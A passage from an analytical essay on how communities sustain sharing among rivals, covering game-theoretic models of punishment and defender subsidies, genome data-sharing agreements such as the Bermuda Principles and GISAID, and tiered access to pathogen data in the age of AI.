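Penalties are hard to start because few people will pay for enforcement while most are free riding. In the model in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), a matching fund can solve this problem by first rewarding people who co-operate, including those who pay for punishment. The fund eventually disappears once pooled punishment has taken hold. For a community that has stopped sharing, this suggests rewarding sharers first and introducing penalties later.

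Most of these models assume that people who leave do no harm. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, and one of their examples is an influential member leaving a knowledge-sharing group. When leaving had a high payoff and did no harm, punishers came to dominate if the group multiplied its members' contributions by at least two. When each departure damaged the shared good, the multiplier had to exceed three. Penalties may therefore be harder to sustain in a knowledge commons that loses its best contributors, which is when they are most needed.

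Penalties can also discourage behaviour that benefits the public. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies racing to build AI, where a developer can work faster by skipping safety precautions but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. If skipping them makes development 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, regulation helps only when that risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range developers choose safety without regulation, and below it everyone does better if they skip the precautions. Similarly, a ban on scooping mathematicians by completing their proofs would protect authors but delay theorems, so it is worth having only if mathematicians' silence would harm the field more than the delay.

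### Subsidising the defenders

A community that cannot catch attackers can still make attacks less profitable. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models a population of attackers and a population of defenders, with 100 members each in the main example. Attackers either attack or hold back. Defenders choose high defence, which uses advanced AI tools and costs 0.41, or low defence, which uses basic tools and costs 0.20. Players tend to copy higher earners in their own population. The paper's main settings give these payoffs.

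| | Defender with high defence | Defender with low defence | Attacker facing high defence | Attacker facing low defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| No attack | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Low defence gives each defender a slightly higher payoff whether or not anyone attacks. But attacks are profitable only against low defence, so if every defender chose high defence, the attackers would give up and each defender's payoff would be 0.34 instead of 0.19. Without intervention, the defenders copy one another and settle on low defence, and the attacks continue.

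Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always use high defence whatever it earns them and could be government agencies or regulated companies. Ordinary defenders sometimes copy them, and three committed defenders in a hundred are enough to spread high defence widely. But high defence still earns less than low defence, so when players reliably copy the higher earner, defenders return to low defence and the attackers come back. Without a subsidy, the secure state becomes fully stable only when all 100 defenders are committed.

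In the last version of the model, a funder pays the full cost of high defence for the committed defenders only. Six committed defenders are then enough to make the secure state dominant. Players compare average earnings, and paying the costs of six defenders in a hundred raises the average for high defence by 0.06 × 0.41, or about 0.025. High defence was only 0.022 behind under attack, so the sixth subsidy closes the gap.

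The funder needs few subsidies because that gap is small. If high defence cost 0.61 instead of 0.41, the funder would have to pay for 37 defenders. A more basic objection is that ordinary defenders copy an average that includes subsidised defenders. An unsubsidised defender who copies them earns 0.17 under attack, but would have earned 0.19 with low defence. Real organisations that look at their own budgets before buying security tools might not copy them.

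Bashir and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets of payoffs. On average, six committed defenders raised the proportion of high defence from 58 to 81 per cent, and subsidising them raised it to nearly 100 per cent. The rate of successful attacks fell from 13.4 to 10.8 per cent with commitment and to 8.8 per cent with the subsidy.

The paper's claim that subsidies also make defenders better off is weaker. In the main example, subsidising ten committed defenders raises the average defender's welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. The 0.041 increase is the subsidy itself, ten payments of 0.41 averaged over 100 defenders, and the paper does not deduct what the funder spent. A subsidy benefits everyone when it moves the population out of the state where attacking is worthwhile. Once the population has left that state, further subsidies only change who pays for the defence.

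Bashir and colleagues conclude that supporting defenders works better than penalising attackers, but they do not compare the two at equal cost. In their simpler opening model, raising the cost of an attack above about 0.55 ends attacks. In practice, subsidies have the advantage that a funder can find a maintainer much more easily than the police can find an attacker. Attackers in the model are all alike and never learn new methods, so deterring real ones would probably take a stronger defence.

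### What maintainers receive

The subsidy in the model covers the full cost of strong defence for as long as it is needed. The Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in security grants and the $10,000 that GitHub's fund gives each project are small by comparison.

If an experienced maintainer costs $150,000 a year, an illustrative figure, then $10,000 pays for about three and a half weeks of work, and the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in grants pays 83 people for a year. Six per cent of the 10,000 popular projects in the study of slop pull requests is 600 projects, and paying one maintainer for each would cost $90 million a year, about seven times those grants. The model's six per cent depends too much on its settings to be a target, but the comparison gives an idea of scale.

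Ninety million dollars is only about 1 per cent of what organisations already contribute to open source each year, but employers direct their staff to work on the code their own products need. The projects short of money are mainly those that many companies use but none feels responsible for, such as PHP before its outages.

Open source funders have a better reason to choose a few projects than the one in the model, because a subsidised library protects everybody who installs its updates, even if no other project copies its methods. In the model, a subsidised defender helps others only by setting an example. Funders should therefore start with the projects that the most other software depends on. They should also keep paying, because maintainers still face the same queue of reports after a grant runs out.

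### Sharing within a closed circle

Communities that can neither identify exploiters nor pay for protection may decide to share only among people they trust. Ostrom's principles work much better in such groups because the members know one another, can see who contributes, and can warn someone before expelling them.

Suppose a circle gives its members half as much help as the whole field would, a return of 5 instead of 10, but reduces the chance of exploitation from 0.5 to 0.1. If everyone in the circle shares, each member earns 5 − 1 − 0.8 = 3.2, which is more than the 2 from withholding. In an open field where 60 per cent of people share, a sharer earns only 1. The circle therefore preserves criticism, help and the habit of sharing when the open field would lose them.

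Larger circles are more likely to leak. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of letting an idea slip, the chance that somebody does is about 8 per cent in a circle of eight and 33 per cent in a circle of forty. Even a rumour can be enough, as the Navier–Stokes episode showed. A circle has to stay small to keep its secrets, so its members lose some of the help that made sharing worthwhile.

Sharing within a circle mostly leaves out people who know nobody inside, such as students at less famous universities, amateurs, and specialists in other fields who might have seen a use for the idea. Circles may also become wary of junior visitors, like the graduate student who heard about a group's unfinished work and sent its leader an AI-generated proof. A circle that stops admitting newcomers will shrink as its members retire, just as a software project does when it turns newcomers away.

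A circle can also damage the open field. Suppose 75 per cent of a field share publicly and the threshold is 70 per cent. If sharers who make up a tenth of the field go private but keep reading what others publish, public sharing falls to 65 per cent and starts to unravel. The circle's members may be safer, but the remaining public sharers now have a reason to stop.

Boundaries can be less sharp. Some critics whom Cox and colleagues cite thought Ostrom drew them too rigidly. They described access rights that weaken gradually with distance, and African herders whose territories overlap in zones where groups negotiate access case by case. Researchers could similarly show drafts to collaborators, explain the outline to a seminar, and publish the finished paper, so that outsiders still get the work eventually.

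The time to reopen a single piece of work is when publishing it no longer puts anyone at much risk. That may be when a proof is complete and its authors can claim priority, or when most users have installed the fix for a security flaw. A disclosure embargo restricts information to a closed group until a set date.

Reopening a whole field takes more co-ordination, and a circle can help because its members still share and can act together. In the earlier collapse, only 5 per cent of the field still shared publicly when the exploitation cost returned to 9 and the threshold to 38 per cent. If a circle containing 35 per cent of the field then started publishing on the same day, public sharing would jump to 40 per cent and keep growing. A circle containing 20 per cent would raise it only to 25 per cent, below the threshold, and its members would soon have reason to withdraw again.

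The members may not want to try sharing publicly. Each earns at least 3.2 inside the circle but would earn only 2.2 in public at first, although they would eventually earn 8.2 if the whole field shared. A funder could make up the difference during the transition. The members could also agree on a release date when they form the circle, before they get used to its advantages. Some genome researchers did this in their data-sharing agreements.

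## Data-sharing agreements in genomics

In UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler recalls that before the 1990s, successful geneticists held on to their data for as long as possible. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, then persuaded laboratories in six countries to put their data online before analysing them. Its agreements are the longest test of deliberate rules for sharing among rivals, and Auffinger cites them as a precedent for mathematics.

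### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Ninety-nine per cent of it remained to be done, and they wanted to keep laboratories from duplicating work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led large sequencing centres in Britain and the United States, proposed that everyone release new data daily. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had long shared unfinished results to catch errors and co-ordinate their work.

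Under the Bermuda Principles, as set out in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, centres were to release assembled stretches of sequence "as soon as possible". Some centres would release those longer than 1,000 DNA letters automatically every day. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases at once. These terms are looser than the 24-hour release rule people usually describe. In 1997, some centres were still releasing data only every three months.

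Quick release also made it harder to patent genes of unknown function, because an inventor cannot patent what is already public. It stopped the big centres from using their data before anyone else could see it.

The loudest objections were about quality. Maynard Olson, a leading genome scientist who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than a day to tell whether its machine was working. One delegate said many people disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Sulston replied that the daily data were only a preliminary version, which people could use or ignore.

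The principles came with a register of who was sequencing what. A centre could claim a region for up to a year, which protected it from being overtaken while it worked. From 1997, its claims could cover only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before, so a centre that did not share its data could claim almost nothing.

### Publishing first on someone else's data

The register did not protect the centres' analysis of the sequence they had produced. They usually planned to publish papers about it, and anyone could now download the data and publish first. A 1992 American policy had given laboratories six months before release, partly so they could gain some scientific advantage from their effort. The Bermuda Principles removed most of that delay.

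In January 2003 about 40 people, including data producers, users and journal editors, met in Fort Lauderdale to deal with this problem. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) divides responsibility among three groups:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Funders | Make free release a condition of grants, and pay producers to maintain the data and do a first analysis |
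| Producers | Release good data immediately, and publish a description of the project at the start |
| Users | Cite the producers, and respect their interest in publishing their own analysis |

The project description was a new kind of publication that others could cite before any results appeared. In the two-step example, it would raise the credit for the first step. Users could still do whatever they liked with the data. Participants at the meeting concluded that guaranteeing producers the first paper would require restrictions that defeated the purpose of early release. Producers had to accept occasional discourtesy by users as "a necessary risk".

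Producers could accept that risk partly because the agreement covered only "community resource projects", whose main purpose was to create data for others. The centres that ran them often faced little direct competition, and funders paid them for the data whether or not they published the best paper. The meeting's participants left sharing voluntary for data from ordinary research and asked scientists to develop incentives for it.

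Because the agreement relied on courtesy, its terms were unclear. According to Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement*, researchers argued for years about whether it tacitly gave producers the right to publish first. Funders' rules also differed. *Toward Unrestricted Use of Public Genomic Data* (2019) notes that some agencies require immediate release, while others let investigators keep data private until their first publication. Cautious users might therefore wait for a producer's paper while others went ahead.

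### What made the agreements hold

*Bermuda's Legacy* treats the Bermuda Principles as a significant achievement of "private ordering", in which a field makes its own rules. The scientists wrote the rules but could not have enforced them alone. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the Human Genome Project's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid data release a condition of their grants.

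They also put pressure on other countries. Germany's research ministry let its laboratories keep their data confidential for a period, and had promised a group of companies three months of privileged access after that. In March 1997 two American officials, Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, wrote to the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. A leading German sequencer, André Rosenthal, threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the policy. It later said it could not trace any patent to the companies' privileged access.

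A funder with that much influence can remove the tipping threshold. In the threshold model, with the exploitation cost at 5, someone who withholds earns 2 and the only person sharing earns −5. If withholding also means losing a grant worth 7, both earn −5 and the threshold falls from 70 per cent to zero, so nobody has to trust that others will share.

Centres that were not sharing were also easy to spot, because everyone knew how much sequence each centre had promised and could count how much it had released. Elbert Branscomb, who directed an American sequencing institute, called the system "punishment by public humiliation". Monitoring became even easier in 1999, when the project concentrated its work in five main centres, whose leaders often held weekly phone calls.

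Journals mattered less than funders, but the Fort Lauderdale agreement relied on peer review to check that users treated data producers fairly. Producers also needed journals because scientists still earned credit through papers. But journals could also weaken the rules. In 2001 *Science* published a draft of the human genome by a private company, Celera, and let it keep the data on its own website under restrictions.

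### What restricted data cost

Celera, led by the geneticist Craig Venter, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It could download everything the public laboratories released each day, and it openly used their data in its own version. The public funders still kept their data open. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project's leaders told Congress that daily release was a reason to keep paying for it. They could respond this way because governments and charities that wanted the data to be public funded the project, so it didn't depend on selling access.

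*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) uses the race between Celera and the public project to sequence the human genome to measure how restrictions affect later research. Between 2001 and 2003, 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, were available only from Celera. Academics could use them free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone developing a product had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest.

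By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each gene that the public project had sequenced in 2001. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the public project's. These gaps probably exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones.

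Williams followed Celera's genes before and after they became public, and compared those released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes would be released in 2003. Research on a gene increased as soon as it became public, but scientists continued to know less about the effects of the genes released in 2003. Across her tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

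That is a large loss from a restriction that lasted two years at most and gave academics access. It does not show that Celera did harm overall, because the company's challenge also pushed the public project to finish by 2003 instead of 2005, and Williams does not weigh that gain against the loss. Her study does not test the 24-hour rule either, although Maxson Jones and colleagues cite it in support of daily sharing. She compared restricted data with free data, so monthly release might have worked almost as well.

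### GISAID and countries that distrusted open databases

The Bermuda Principles suited wealthy countries whose laboratories could use one another's data. Other governments feared that they would supply the data while someone else benefited. In 2007 Indonesia, which had one of the highest death tolls from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization. It objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford.

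GISAID, a database for influenza sequences that opened in 2008, offered a compromise between secrecy and unrestricted release. Contributors keep their rights in the data. Users must register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with anyone who has not accepted the same terms. The large public databases do not require users to identify themselves or accept such terms. In terms of the threshold model, GISAID's agreement raises the reciprocal return and makes exploiters easier to identify.

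When the coronavirus pandemic began, laboratories around the world could already send sequences to GISAID on terms their governments accepted. GISAID became the main collection of coronavirus genomes and now holds more than 15 million. Laboratories have continued to contribute since the emergency ended. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026) counts 19,109 genomes from samples taken between 1 July and 25 October 2026, or about 160 a day. No comparison like Williams's exists to show how many of the contributing countries would have used an unrestricted database instead.

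In 2021 hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus genomes to go into unrestricted databases as well, partly because GISAID's ban on redistributing data makes it hard to publish the full dataset behind a result. In March 2023, researchers outside China analysed genetic data that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID from the Wuhan market linked to many early cases. They found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that had tested positive, and published a report before the Chinese team's own paper appeared. GISAID suspended their access, saying they had broken its terms.

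GISAID was enforcing the protection against scooping that had persuaded many laboratories to contribute, but in this case it was also penalising people who were investigating the origin of a pandemic. The journal *Science* investigated GISAID that year and reported that other researchers had lost access without a clear explanation and that it was hard to find out who ran the organisation. GISAID met Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries, but not her principle that monitors should answer to users.

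### Tiered access to pathogen data

Bermuda, Fort Lauderdale and GISAID all dealt with harm to the people who produced the data, but a newer concern is harm to the public. Developers now train AI models on biological data, and some security researchers fear that detailed data on dangerous viruses could enable a model to help someone start a pandemic. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering.

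*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes tiered access to biological data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Controls get stricter at each level above it and would apply only to a narrow set of newly created data. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs inside a secure computing facility and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use patient records in this way.

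The proposal leaves published data alone, so no one would have to try to recall copies already in circulation. It might also let developers keep publishing the weights of biological models. The developers of two such models left some viral data out of training, and the models then did worse on tests involving viruses. But *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that further training may undo this protection. Open models would be safer if the missing data were hard to obtain, so restricting a small amount of data could help keep the models open.

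This depends on models needing the restricted data to acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revising if models can learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also supports tiered access but considers how broad the controls must be an open question. Broader controls would block more routes to misuse but also burden many more researchers whose work has nothing to do with pandemics.

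*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), written by a supporter of the proposal, raises the hardest practical objection to it by applying it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first coronavirus genome on 10 January, and vaccine developers used it and the studies that followed to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those later studies might have fallen into the restricted levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel of experts would first have had to recognise the outbreak as significant while its scale was still unknown.

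One solution would be to let restrictions on a virus's data lapse when the virus starts spreading among people, unless the panel votes to keep them. This could release some data that the panel would have preferred to hold back, but a slow panel would no longer delay a vaccine. GISAID's history suggests that researchers who lose access should also be able to appeal to someone other than the body that removed it.

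Most measures adopted so far are voluntary, such as the two developers' decisions to leave out viral data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative for controlling access to biological AI tools. That framework, published in January 2026, is also a proposal. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues were still making recommendations on biological data and proposing US legislation on biosecurity and AI.

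### What mathematics and software lack

The conditions that made the genome agreements work are mostly missing in the two fields where AI has made exploitation cheaper most quickly.

| | Human Genome Project | Mathematics | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the work | Five main centres from 1999 | Thousands of individuals and small groups | Companies, and volunteers in many countries |
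| Who pays | Two funders paid for 90 per cent of human sequencing | Mostly universities, through salaries | Employers, customers, small grants or nobody |
| Can others see withholding? | Yes, by comparing promised and released sequence | Rarely, since nobody can count unspoken ideas | Closed code is visible, but a hidden flaw is not |
| Who might exploit it | Rival laboratories and companies, mostly identifiable | Colleagues, strangers and AI companies | Rival companies and anonymous attackers |

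Mathematicians need little equipment, so the threat of losing a grant would influence them less than it did sequencing centres. Funders could still require prompt publication of finished work, but mathematicians mostly do that already. The retreat has begun with outlines, open questions and conversation, which grant conditions cannot easily cover. The Fort Lauderdale agreement's exclusion of ordinary research would also apply here, because its rules were for people whose job was to supply data to others, while a doctoral student's job is to prove theorems under their own name.

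Mathematicians could copy the register of claims, but it would probably work less well for them. A centre revealed nothing new by announcing that it would sequence part of chromosome 9, since everyone knew the chromosome existed and that somebody would sequence it. But if two people announce that they expect to solve a particular problem within the year, rivals learn which problem is ready to be solved. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes equations contained little more than that. A register might therefore suit routine work, such as checking proofs or translating known results into Lean, better than new ideas.

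The companies that overtake mathematicians are few and identifiable, as the sequencing centres were. If they all accepted the same release conditions, mathematicians could see whether each one kept them. But no body has the power over the companies' income that the National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust had over the sequencing centres' income. The mathematicians' advisory group can publish its disapproval, but it cannot cut the companies' funding.

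No funder or journal has power over a criminal who searches public code for flaws. An agreement can at most bind the defenders, for example by requiring companies that depend on a program to share the flaws they find with its maintainers and pay for repairs. Genome funders could demand a great deal from data producers because they paid for the machines, staff and databases. A $10,000 grant does not put an open-source project under the same obligation, and most of the companies that use the project have given it nothing.
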